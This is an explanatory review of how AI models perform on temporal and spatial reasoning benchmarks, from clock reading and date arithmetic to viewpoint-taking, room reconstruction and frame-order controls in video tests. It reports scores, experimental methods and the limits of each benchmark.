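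ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, consists of 720 questions about 180 clocks with 36 face designs. There are four types of question. The model must first determine whether a clock shows a possible time and, if so, read it. The other three types require it to add or subtract time, turn one hand by a given angle, or convert the time to another time zone.

At the benchmark's launch, the best of 11 models read the clocks correctly 13.3% of the time, while five people averaged 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Grok 4 called 63.3% of the clocks impossible, although only 37 of the 180 (20.6%) were. A model that rejects most clocks will get many of the impossible ones right without reading their hands, so some of its correct answers are weak evidence that it can tell the time.

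Scores have risen quickly since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 50.1% for the top model and 90.1% for people. Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 66.7% by September 2026. The human figure varies slightly between sources, so the scores may not all come from the same version of the test. Even so, the best model was still more than 20 points behind people in September.

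Long written reasoning did not help the models on an earlier ClockBench leaderboard. Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its reasoning version. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. One possible explanation on the leaderboard page is that the task requires reasoning with the image itself, which may be hard to do in writing. Correct arithmetic will not fix the answer if the model has already misjudged the angle of a clock hand.

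Training images may also contribute, because watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) reports a strong effect on models that draw clocks, which had to put three clocks in each image. When the prompt gave no time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of images. When the prompt gave three times in digits, the 20 current models drew all three clocks correctly in 34% of images. Adding a drawn reference dial raised this to 75%. Models that read clocks may have a similar bias, but the experiment tested only drawing.

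### Are temporal arithmetic and temporal semantics separate abilities?

Test of Time's two halves follow the common division between temporal arithmetic and temporal semantics. If these are separate abilities, training a model on one set of date calculations should improve its score on another. Abbood and colleagues tested this by training models on one benchmark and measuring how their scores changed on others.

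This experiment used only TRAM and Test of Time, because these were the two benchmarks that could be divided into arithmetic and semantic parts. Test of Time is already divided this way. For TRAM, the experiment followed an earlier classification that treats questions about arithmetic, frequency, duration and ambiguous times as arithmetic. Questions about ordering, story completion, relations between events, and whether one statement follows from another were treated as semantic.

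The researchers trained each of the six small models separately on each of the four parts, then tested it on all four. They used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the correct ones more likely. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Trained on | TRAM, arithmetic | TRAM, semantic | Test of Time, arithmetic | Test of Time, semantic |
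|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM, arithmetic | +23.1 | +11.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| TRAM, semantic | +3.4 | +15.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Test of Time, arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Test of Time, semantic | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +6.8 |

Models improved by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the part of the benchmark they had trained on, but their scores on the matching part of the other benchmark changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. For example, training on TRAM's arithmetic added less than a point to Test of Time's arithmetic. The training method does not seem to explain the lack of transfer, since other researchers have found that it produces gains across different mathematics benchmarks.

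Training on TRAM's arithmetic part raised scores on its semantic part by an average of 11.1 points. This was the only large gain outside the training material, and it was mostly a formatting effect. TRAM's scoring program accepts an answer only if the model writes a set sentence ending in the letter of an option. Training on either part teaches the model to write this sentence, which raises its score on the other part too. One model started at 10.0% on the semantic part, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the program could not read many of its answers. The median gain across the six models was only 1.9 points, so a few large gains pulled up the average. Test of Time showed no such effect because its two halves use different answer formats.

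The researchers also reversed the reward, so that a model earned the most for a wrong answer in the right format. Again, the largest losses were usually on the training material, but the losses extended further to other material than the gains had. Training models to get Test of Time's arithmetic wrong lowered their scores by 26.0 points on that arithmetic, 12.3 on the benchmark's semantic half and 10.1 on TRAM's arithmetic. This could be because the tests rely on some shared skill, or because the models learned a general habit of answering wrongly.

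In a separate analysis, GPT-4o rated items from all nine datasets on 18 demands, such as everyday knowledge, reading comprehension, logic and quantitative reasoning. The ratings did not separate arithmetic from semantic items. In Test of Time, 679 semantic items were rated as having a high quantitative demand, compared with 41 arithmetic items. This is partly because some "semantic" questions ask how long something lasted or how many events fell within a period.

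Quantitative reasoning was the single highest demand in 15 of 8,530 training items, and logic in one. When the researchers trained the models on items that leaned towards either logic or calculation, knowledge of everyday life and the social sciences improved more, on average, than logic or calculation did. They also trained the models on 428 difficult logic and mathematics problems unrelated to time. This improved the models' logical and quantitative scores, but their average accuracy on the temporal questions barely changed (−0.06 points).

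Abbood and colleagues conclude that models do well on current benchmarks mainly by remembering how time usually works. The evidence that calculation and logic are not the main obstacle is fairly strong, at least for the small models they tested. The evidence that a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle is weaker.

The knowledge ratings depend on which model rates the items. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave everyday knowledge an average demand of 0.36, while GPT-4o gave it 1.96 on the same items. GPT-4o seems to have counted a passage about medieval history as requiring knowledge even when the passage contained everything needed to answer. With Gemini's ratings, knowledge still improved more than logic or calculation, but the largest gains were mostly in social science rather than everyday knowledge.

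The average gain in knowledge came largely from the two Llama models. Their everyday-knowledge scores started at about 1.6 and 2.2 and rose by 0.18 to 1.29 across the training conditions. The two Qwen models' scores changed by −0.04 to +0.34. The smaller Gemma model improved most in logic in five of the six conditions.

The researchers also grouped TRAM's duration questions with arithmetic, although a question like MCTACO's on the length of a speech requires almost none. Because the group is mixed, its poor transfer leaves open whether models have a real skill of date calculation that better-chosen items could isolate. The result suggests that a high score for "temporal arithmetic" on one benchmark is a poor guide to the score under the same label on another.

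The main transfer experiment covers only two benchmarks and no model above 12 billion parameters. One larger model, Qwen3-32B, was trained only on TRAM, because the long prompts in Test of Time made training on it too expensive. Training on TRAM's arithmetic raised this model's score on that part by 3.9 points, on Test of Time's arithmetic by 3.7, and on Test of Time's semantic half by 1.9, which looks like some transfer of arithmetic skill. However, training on TRAM's semantic part raised the score on TRAM's arithmetic by 2.7 points and on Test of Time's semantic half by only 1.9, which does not fit two separate abilities. With only one larger model, it is unclear whether its results differed because of its size or through ordinary variation.

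## What do still-image benchmarks reveal about spatial understanding?

A question about a photograph tests perception and reasoning together, as the clock questions do. The early photographic benchmarks kept the reasoning simple by limiting each item to one relation between two objects, so a wrong answer usually meant that the model had misread that relation.

### One relation in one photograph

*Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) paired photographs with short captions such as "The cow is ahead of the person". The model had to say whether each caption was true. The benchmark, VSR, has 10,972 items and covers 66 relations. To write a caption, a worker looked at two photographs that both showed the same kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and chose a relation that held in only one of them. This discouraged trivial choices such as "near".

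VSR's captions do not specify a frame of reference, so some are ambiguous in the same way as the instruction about the plant and the sofa. The researchers marked a caption true if it held in either frame, so "left of" and "right of" can both be true of the same picture. A model has to account for both frames and for which way the objects face. Two people averaged 95.4% on a sample of 500 items, while the best models of 2022 scored around 70%. Those models did especially badly on relations that depend on orientation, such as "facing".

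In everyday photographs, a model can often guess the spatial relation from the objects alone, because a mug is usually on a table and not under it. To remove this clue, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed a mug on a table, under it, to its left and to its right, keeping the camera and lighting almost unchanged. Their benchmark, What'sUp, has 205 such sets of four photographs. For each photograph, the model picks from four captions that differ only in the preposition. Recognizing the objects does not help, because the same two appear in all four pictures, and a model that always answers "on" gets one picture in four right.

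A stricter score gives credit only if the model gets all four pictures in a set right. Random guessing scores 25% on single pictures but only 0.4% on sets. The best of the 18 models scored 47.8% on single pictures, and people scored 100% on a sample. On 25 of the sets, four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, averaged 31% on the spatial relation. The same models scored 100% when the researchers recolored the objects and asked about color, so they could tell the objects apart. One likely cause of the low spatial scores is that image captions rarely describe positions. Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large training set.

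### Depth, matching points and several views

BLINK (2024) went beyond naming relations, with 14 visual tasks that people can solve at a glance. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes them as designed so that a text description of the picture is not enough to solve them. In the depth task, the model decides which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In the correspondence task, it finds the point in a second picture that matches a marked point in the first. In the multi-view task, according to *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024), the model sees frames from the beginning and end of a video and works out how the camera moved.

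*Perception Tokens Enhance Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2024) introduced HardBLINK, a harder version of the depth task that uses the same pictures with three, four or five marked points and no answer choices. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (April 2026) used HardBLINK in place of the original depth task. *Seek-and-View Reasoning for Multi-View Spatial Understanding* (2026) still includes the multi-view task in its evaluation, though the task has only 133 items.

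By 2025, the best reasoning models had largely solved the simplest tests of spatial relations. *OmniSpatial* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 90% on two of these earlier tests, SpatialBot-Bench and EmbSpatial. The paper introduces a benchmark meant to cover harder problems, with about 8,400 questions in 50 subcategories. The questions are drawn from web images, driving tests, psychological tests and earlier datasets. About 1,500 form the test set, and the rest are for training.

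On OmniSpatial, o3 scored 77.1% on questions from the camera's viewpoint, such as which side the students are on as you enter a classroom. Its score fell to 48.4% on allocentric questions and 48.2% on questions from hypothetical viewpoints. On geometric reasoning, it scored 29.7%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

### Taking another viewpoint

*SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) divides viewpoint-taking into seven groups of tasks. The easier ones include recognizing the same car from different angles. In the hardest, the model has to predict how a table full of objects would look from another side. GPT-5 had the highest overall score of any model tested, 78.5%, compared with 91.2% for people.

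One SpinBench item shows a person before and after turning their head. The model has to say which way the person turned, either from the person's own perspective or from the viewer's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 97% from the viewer's perspective but only 17% from the person's own. With two options, 17% is far below chance, so the model seems to have kept answering from the viewer's perspective even when asked for the person's. GPT-5 scored about 81% from the viewer's perspective and 78% from the person's own. People also found this item hard, scoring about 62% and 80% respectively.

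*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests for the same mistake more directly. A card that reads "81" to the camera reads "18" to a toy monkey on the other side. One of the wrong options is "81", which a model would choose if it repeated the camera's view.

SpinBench's tabletop scenes help separate a model's ability to read a picture from its ability to imagine the scene from another viewpoint. The scores below are corrected for chance, so 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect.

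| Question about a tabletop scene | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, in the picture shown | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| In front or behind, in the picture shown | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Which object would be closer from the back? | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Which object would be on the left from the side? | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Which picture shows the scene from a new side? | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The view from the back is easy to work out because near and far swap. From the side, depth in the original picture becomes left and right. If a can is close to the camera and a box is behind it, someone looking across the table from its left side has the far side of the scene on their left, so they see the box to the left of the can.

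The researchers also stated the original relation in words, so the models did not have to read it from the picture. GPT-5's score on the side view rose only from 0.38 to 0.53, so most of its difficulty was with the change of viewpoint.

### Folding, rotating and assembling

Other benchmarks are based on puzzles that psychologists use to test spatial ability. In a fold-and-punch item, someone folds a sheet of paper, punches a hole in it and unfolds it, and the model must predict where the holes are. For example, if the right half folds over the left and the punch goes through near the bottom left corner, the open sheet has a hole near each bottom corner.

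*Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) has 559 items across ten tasks, one of which is fold-and-punch. The 32 models tested averaged 25.4% on that task, which is about the guessing rate. On the whole benchmark, the models averaged 28.4%, while people scored 76.8%. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking, scored 42.0%.

Spatial-DISE divides tasks by whether they concern one object or several, and by whether the model has to imagine a movement. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 38.3% on tasks that required imagining a movement and 23.6% on those that didn't, though the latter might seem easier. Doubao matched people at assembling separate parts into a whole, scoring 61.9% to their 61.1%. According to Huang and colleagues, it treated the puzzle as a calculation, comparing edges, angles and connection points.

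Results on *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also vary greatly between tasks. The benchmark has 12 tasks, 11 of which use items generated by programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of any model, 44.7%, compared with 82.5% for people.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an arrow through a series of moves | 95.0% | 90.0% | 28.8% |
| Predict the holes in a folded sheet | 43.3% | 93.8% | 19.2% |
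| Match a cube to its flat pattern | 31.7% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| Rotate a block of cubes | 32.5% | 79.2% | 27.5% |

One possible explanation is that a model can write down the arrow's position after each move. To do the same with a block of cubes, it would first have to work out the position of every cube from the picture.

The two research groups disagree about why models fail. Huang and colleagues classified 72.5% of 200 sampled wrong answers as reasoning errors and 17.5% as perceptual errors. Wang and colleagues mainly blame perception and spatial transformation rather than high-level reasoning. Part of the disagreement is about labels, because Huang and colleagues count a failure to imagine a rotation or fold as a reasoning error. Huang's group also relied partly on another Doubao model to sort the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

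Training on similar puzzles helps, but much of the gain is specific to the training material, as it was with questions about time. After training on Spatial-DISE's set of over 12,000 puzzles, a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved from 26.1% to 47.0% on the benchmark. On five other spatial benchmarks, it gained between 1.5 points and 12.2 points (on OmniSpatial). When trained on only one of the four kinds of task, it improved mostly on that kind.

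### Imagining a changed room

*MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) adds questions about changes to a real room. Each of its 1,003 items includes photographs from a set of three taken of the same room with a phone. The researchers photographed 120 private rooms themselves, so models are unlikely to have seen the pictures in training.

In one item, the model has to imagine moving a nightstand 3.5 metres towards the camera, then say how far the nightstand would be from the sofa and in which direction. This would be simple if the model were given coordinates. For example, if the nightstand started 1 metre to the right of the sofa and 3.5 metres further from the camera, it would end up 1 metre to the sofa's right. But the model is working from photographs, so it has to estimate the starting positions first.

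The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 34.6% overall, while the majority answer of three people was right 87.9% of the time. Each item has 8 to 24 options, so random guessing scores about 4% to 13%.

Most options combine a direction with a distance, which helps to show where models go wrong. On questions about moving or rotating an object, the 15 models averaged 18.0% when the correct direction was straight left or right, but 7.4% when it was straight towards or away from the camera. They also scored higher on questions about moving an object in a straight line (21.8%) than on questions about rotating it around another object (13.5%).

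### Finding the view that does not fit

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine several views into one consistent scene. Each of the 1,000 items has four computer-rendered views of a room. Three show the same room, and the fourth shows it after the researchers changed something. The model has to find the view that contradicts the others and explain why.

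In one item, views B and D show a basketball, while views A and C do not. View C leaves out the part of the room where the ball should be, so it is consistent with B and D. View A shows that spot without a ball, so the answer is A, the inconsistent view. Cao and colleagues also tried picking the picture that looks most different, using 17 image-comparison models. These scored between 16.9% and 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

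People scored 83.3%, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7%, and none of the other five models reached 25%. When graders also required a valid explanation, GPT-6 Astra Pro's score fell to 34.9%. The model's accuracy depended heavily on the type of change.

| Change to the room | Items | GPT-6 Astra Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 101 | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| Object replaced or its appearance changed | 101 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
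| Room mirrored | 101 | 64.4% | 95.1% |
| Object removed | 101 | 61.4% | 98.0% |
| Object moved | 250 | 27.2% | 71.6% |
| Object rotated | 346 | 7.2% | 76.0% |

Almost 60% of the items involve moved or rotated objects, which lowers the overall score. If all six item types counted equally, GPT-6 Astra Pro would score 55.9% and people 89.1%.

The 7.2% score on rotated objects is well below chance because some unchanged views look misleadingly different. In an earlier trial with 100 items, Cao and colleagues replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal one. GPT-6 Astra Pro then found every removed or swapped object, and its accuracy on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. The model can usually recognize a change when one view shows it plainly.

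The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra Pro exact camera data, including each camera's position and direction. On a set of 100 items, accuracy rose from 24% to 61%, but the data explains only part of that gain. The prompt also told the model how to compare the views, and those instructions alone raised accuracy to 40%. Some of the rise to 40% may come simply from asking again, because the researchers selected the items partly by the model's original answers, and a smaller share of those answers were correct than in the full test.

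The fairer comparison is between 40% and 61%, and nearly half of that gain came from moved objects, where accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. With camera data, the model can better tell whether an object has moved or only appears to have moved because the camera did. Accuracy on rotated objects was still only 38.9%. When GPT-6 Astra built its own 3D reconstruction without camera data, it scored 47% overall and got only 3 of the 20 moved objects right.

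Training on the task also helped. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 items and tested it on 201 items from other rooms. Its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when training used only the correct answers, and to 41.8% when it also included explanations. The added benefit of explanations is uncertain because each method had only one training run and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The model trained with explanations was also sensitive to the order of the pictures. When tested on each item with the pictures in four different orders, it was right in all four for only 11.9% of items.

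### What separates the solved tests from the unsolved ones?

Models do well when a single picture shows the answer, such as which of two objects is on the left. They do much worse when they have to combine views or imagine a change. In *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025), one group of seven models scored 44% to 84% on spatial relations, but 33% to 44% on multi-view reasoning and 23% to 31% on spatial imagination.

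Combining views and imagining a new viewpoint are different problems, and *Representing the Unseen* (2026) tests them with separate sets of questions. MindEdit-Bench tests them together. In one task, the model imagines standing at one object and facing another, then locates a third. The best model score was 31.3% when all three objects were in one photograph and 20.0% when they were spread across several. People scored 88.0% and 85.7%, a small difference.

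Scores are lowest when the answer depends on an object's exact position or angle in three dimensions, as with moved and rotated objects. The need for several views or an imagined change does not fully explain the scores. GPT-6 Astra Pro has to compare views to find two swapped objects, and it is right 92.1% of the time. GPT-5 can work out which object would be closer from the back. The first task only requires noticing which object is where, and the second only requires reversing an answer. Camera data greatly improves scores on moved objects, which supports the explanation that exact positions and angles are the main difficulty.

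Models tend to be less accurate on the types of question that take people longer. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues timed twelve people on SpinBench and found a correlation of −0.54 between how long they took and the models' average accuracy across 51 types of question. That leaves about 70% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and there are clear exceptions. On Spatial-DISE, people took longest to assemble 3D parts, averaging 59.2 seconds, yet this was the task on which Doubao matched human performance.

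## What do video benchmarks test about layout, motion and order?

A photograph shows a scene from one place at one moment. In a video, the camera can move and time passes, so researchers can also test whether a model can recall a layout shown in pieces, follow a moving object, or identify which of two events came first.

### Remembering a room

Yang and colleagues built VSI-Bench from 288 videos in three public collections of indoor scans: 150 from ARKitScenes, 88 from ScanNet and 50 from ScanNet++. Each video shows a home, workplace or industrial space, filmed with a moving camera. The collections include a 3D model of each space, with a labeled box around each object. A program uses the 3D model to generate the questions, but the VLM receives only the video.

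The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, divided into eight tasks.

| Group | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Object count | How many chairs are in the room? |
| Configuration | Relative distance | Which of these four objects is closest to the TV? |
| Configuration | Relative direction | If I stand by the sofa and face the TV, where is the chair? |
| Configuration | Route plan | Fill in the missing turns on the way from the bed to the toilet. |
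| Measurement | Object size | How long is the sofa's longest side? |
| Measurement | Room size | What is the floor area? |
| Measurement | Absolute distance | How far is the kettle from the suitcase? |
| Spatiotemporal | Appearance order | In what order do these four objects first appear? |

For seven of the tasks, the program puts object names into a template and calculates the answer from the scan. People wrote the routes for the route-planning task. Suppose the scan places the sofa at (0, 0), the TV at (0, 4) and the chair at (2, −1). If someone stands by the sofa and faces the TV, the chair is 2 metres to their right and 1 metre behind them, so the answer is "back-right". For absolute distance, the program samples points inside the two objects' boxes and takes the smallest distance between them. For appearance order, it finds when each object first covers enough pixels.

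The program also leaves out ambiguous questions. In the relative distance task, it drops a question if the distances from the target to any two of the four options are within 15 cm of each other, or within 30 cm in rooms larger than 40 square metres. Reviewers then answered the questions without seeing the answer key. When an answer looked wrong, the researchers traced the mistake to its source and corrected other questions with the same problem.

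In the original 2024 results, people averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points above the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had unlimited time and could replay the videos. People scored between 94% and 100% on the configuration tasks and appearance order. The gap was much smaller on the measurement tasks, where a near miss earns partial credit. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be relatively good at estimating quantities. The gap was also small because people are not very good at judging quantities such as a room's floor area by eye.

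### Why did models get rooms wrong?

Yang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro explain its answers, then checked 163 of its mistakes by hand. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning, meaning that the model misjudged a distance, direction or size, or failed to convert the camera's view into a layout of the room. In one video, the camera panned right from the bed to the window, and the model wrote that a robot should turn right there. But the robot was coming from the door, so it had to turn left. The other errors came from misidentified objects or from faulty language and logic. The 71% is only a rough guide to the cause, because the model explained each answer after giving it and may have reached it in some other way.

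Prompting models to reason in writing lowered their average scores. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered the average by about 4%, as did a more elaborate method in which the model compared several plans. Taking the majority answer from five step-by-step attempts lowered it by 1.1%. Scores for object size and room size fell by 8% to 21%, although scores for appearance order and absolute distance improved. The same phrase raised Gemini's accuracy from 77.2% to 79.8% on 500 questions from Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, so the problem was specific to spatial questions. These experiments changed only the prompt, so they do not show how a model trained for long reasoning would perform.

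Drawing a map was more useful. The researchers had Gemini place the center of each object on a 10 × 10 grid, then compared the distances between objects with those on the true map. The distances were right to within one square for 64% of the closest pairs, but for none of the pairs furthest apart. Gemini could place nearby objects fairly well relative to each other, but it could not combine the parts of the room into an accurate whole.

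On relative distance questions, Gemini's accuracy rose from 46% to 56% when it drew a map before answering. With a correct 10 × 10 map it reached 66%, and with a correct 20 × 20 map it reached 78%. Better maps therefore help, but the model still made mistakes even with a correct one. The method also depends on how well the model draws maps. LLaVA-Video-72B, an open model, improved from 36% to 42% with its own maps, while the smaller LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 40% to 32%.

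### Measuring motion

The objects in VSI-Bench stay still. *STI-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added questions about how far and how fast things move. If a car drives 30 metres east and then 40 metres north in 10 seconds, its path length is 70 metres, its displacement is 50 metres (the straight line from start to finish), and its average speed is 7 metres per second. To work this out from a video, a model has to estimate the car's position in metres at several moments. If the camera is also moving, the model has to separate the car's motion from the camera's.

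STI-Bench has 2,064 questions about more than 300 videos of driving scenes, rooms and objects on desks. Three of its eight tasks are static and five are dynamic. Each question has five options, so random guessing scores 20%. The table shows the best score on each task among the ten models tested.

| Task | Type | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes and distances | Static | 38.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
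| Spatial relations | Static | 53.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Locating an object with a 3D box | Static | 39.1% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Displacement and path length | Dynamic | 33.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Speed and acceleration | Dynamic | 38.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Change in the camera's heading | Dynamic | 52.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Describing a trajectory | Dynamic | 54.6% | VideoLLaMA3-7B |
| Camera pose (position and orientation) | Dynamic | 62.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

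Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 41.4%. Models generally did worst at estimating physical quantities, whether or not anything was moving. The scores for individual tasks are uncertain because *RESTI* (Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) found systematic errors in the answer key.

The difficulty also depends on how close the wrong options are. Li and colleagues set the gap between the right answer and the nearest wrong one according to the scene: 0.5 to 5 cm on a desk, 5 to 50 cm indoors, and 0.5 to 5 metres outdoors. In one question about the camera's speed, Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that the camera was circling at a radius of 0.75 metres and calculated 0.235 metres per second. The options included 0.23 and 0.24, and it chose 0.23, which was wrong.

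Another limit was the frame budget, the number of still frames a model receives from a video. Most models got 30 evenly spaced frames, and Claude got 20. In a three-minute video, 30 frames are about six seconds apart. One published example asks for the average speed between 21 and 24 seconds. At that spacing, a model would have at most one frame from the interval, which is not enough to measure speed directly. Li and colleagues also list sparse frames as a cause of errors, so part of the low score reflects the input the models received.

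*ST-VLM* (2025) introduced STKit-Bench, which has 1,400 questions on the distance, speed and direction of moving objects. Some questions require a measurement, and others only require comparing two objects.

### Testing change and order

Other benchmarks test reasoning about time without measuring anything in metres. *TempCompass* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is designed to block two shortcuts. A model may rely on knowing that ice cream in a video is more likely to be melting than freezing, or guess which way a car is moving from the way it faces in a single frame.

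To prevent models from succeeding on content alone, the researchers made sets of videos with the same content but different timing. They played some clips backwards, which reverses the direction of motion and turns melting into freezing. For questions about order, they joined two clips in both orders. For speed, they placed a clip above a faster copy of itself, then swapped the two. A model that relies only on content will give the same answer for both versions, so it will get at least one wrong.

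TempCompass has 410 videos, with 7,540 questions and captioning tasks about the type of action, speed, direction, changes in an object's appearance, and the order of events. On the multiple-choice questions, people scored 97.3% and random guessing 29.9%. The best video model of early 2024, VideoChat2, scored 51.1%, while SPHINX-v2, a model designed for still images, scored 50.9%. Both scored close to 90% on naming the action and between 36% and 46% on everything else. A still picture can often show that someone is swimming, so the action questions do little to test whether a model understands time.

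TOMATO, also from 2024, tests finer details of motion. One item, reproduced in *The Shape of Time* (2026), asks which way a person's hand moved. The options are left, right, left then right, right then left, and not at all. Two of these can involve the same hand positions in a different order. When TOMATO came out, the best model scored 57.3 points below people. TOMATO also proposed three measures for checking any video benchmark. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), describes two of them. Multi-Frame Gain is how much a model improves when it sees several frames instead of one. Frame Order Sensitivity is how much its accuracy depends on seeing the frames in the right order.

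*Video-STR* (2025) evaluates its own model on V-STaR (2025), which asks linked questions about what is in a video, when something happens and where in the frame it is. Linking the questions makes lucky guesses easier to spot, because a model that names the right object but gives the wrong time and place may not have found it in the video. *Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces TempVS, which uses sequences of images that models have to match with descriptions of events and put in order. All 38 models tested struggled, and people did substantially better.

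### Does the order of the frames matter?

Researchers can check whether a benchmark tests temporal reasoning by changing the video and running the same model again. A single random frame contains no motion. Shuffled frames keep the same pictures but lose their order. Reversed frames show smooth motion in the wrong direction. If the questions depend on order, a model given one frame or shuffled frames should do little better than guessing. A model given reversed frames should do worse than guessing, because the video now supports a wrong answer.

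Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Time*, applied these controls to two popular video benchmarks, NExT-QA and MVBench, and to their own benchmark, TVBench. (Their paper is unrelated to the clock and calendar benchmark with the same title.) The table shows the accuracy of Tarsier-34B, one of the strongest video models at the time.

| Input | NExT-QA | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
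| None (random guessing) | 20.0% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| One random frame | 71.3% | 45.1% | 35.0% |
| Shuffled frames | 78.5% | 61.2% | 38.0% |
| Reversed frames | 77.6% | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| Normal video | 79.0% | 67.6% | 55.5% |

A single frame was enough to get most of the score on NExT-QA. On MVBench, playing the video backwards did not affect scores, although all 20 tasks are meant to require temporal understanding. On one of these tasks, identifying how the scene changes, GPT-4o scored 84.0% with a single frame and 83.5% with the video. The wrong options included changes such as "from work to the gym", which a model can rule out from a single frame showing a bus or a prison.

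TVBench closes this gap by naming both scenes in both options, so the choice is between "from the bus to the prison" and "from the prison to the bus". It has ten tasks, with questions from fixed templates and wrong answers that fit the video. On the task about the direction of moving objects, reversing the video lowered Tarsier's accuracy from 48.3% to 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which is good evidence that the model was using motion to answer.

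These controls are informative only if the model can use order. VideoChat2 scored 35.0% on TVBench with normal video and 34.7% with shuffled frames, but both scores were close to chance, so their similarity doesn't show that TVBench fails to test order. Tarsier's results on MVBench are more informative because its TVBench scores show that it can use order when a task requires it.

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger audit, covering 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. It ran the shuffling control on 51 of them, along with a second control in which the model sees only one tenth of the video. Models kept a median of 96% of their normal accuracy with shuffled frames and 78% with one tenth of the video. The audit includes 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test temporal reasoning, and on six of these, models kept over 90% of their accuracy after shuffling.

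The next table gives results for Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. The last two columns show what share of its normal accuracy it kept.

| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Kept, frames shuffled | Kept, one tenth of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVBench | 63% | 48% | 55% |
| VSI-Bench | 61% | 54% | 39% |
| TOMATO | 43% | 66% | 69% |
| MVBench | 69% | 75% | 56% |
| TempCompass | 42% | 83% | 80% |
| Video-MME | 70% | 105% | 75% |

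These shares can be misleading because they include what a model would get by guessing. On TVBench, the model kept 48% of its 63% score, or about 30%, so shuffling removed everything it had scored above chance. TempCompass seems to depend much less on order, but the model's normal score there was low. It kept 83% of 42%, or about 35%. If guessing scores about 30% on these items, as in the original paper, the model lost more than half of its margin over chance.

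The result for MVBench also depends on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost a quarter of its accuracy, while Tarsier had lost less than a tenth. The newer model may be using order to answer questions that older models answered from the scenery. The audit used a sample of at most 300 questions per benchmark, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

The VSI-Bench result is surprising because only one of the benchmark's eight tasks is about order. Frame order probably helps with the other tasks because neighboring frames overlap, and the overlap shows how the camera moved. When the frames are out of order, it is harder to work out how the parts of a room fit together. The score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, fell only from 60% to 51% when the audit shuffled the frames, so this model seems to rely less on their order.

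### Scores in late 2026

Models have become much better at questions about order and motion. In a November 2026 update to TVBench, Cores and colleagues report scores of 87.35% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 86.71% for GPT-6.1 Sol, up from 55.5% for the best model in 2024. Part of the gain may come from better input, because the Gemini models received two frames per second, while some older models received only 16 or 32 frames in total.

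Long reasoning usually helped on TVBench, unlike step-by-step prompting on VSI-Bench in 2024. Turning on long reasoning raised Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 64.74% to 79.09% and Qwen3.5-27B from 67.48% to 74.91%. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 69.93%, lower than the ordinary version's 72.51%.

Song, Xu and colleagues also used their audit to build a new test, Video-Index. They started with 505,518 questions from existing benchmarks. They removed every question that a small model could answer from the text, the options or a single frame, and every question that an even smaller model could answer from 32 frames, in order or shuffled. After Claude Opus 5 checked the answers against the frames, the researchers selected 840 of the hardest remaining questions. The table shows two of the four groups of questions and the overall score.

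| System | Spatial and physical | Temporal | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 80.4% | 83.7% | 79.3% |
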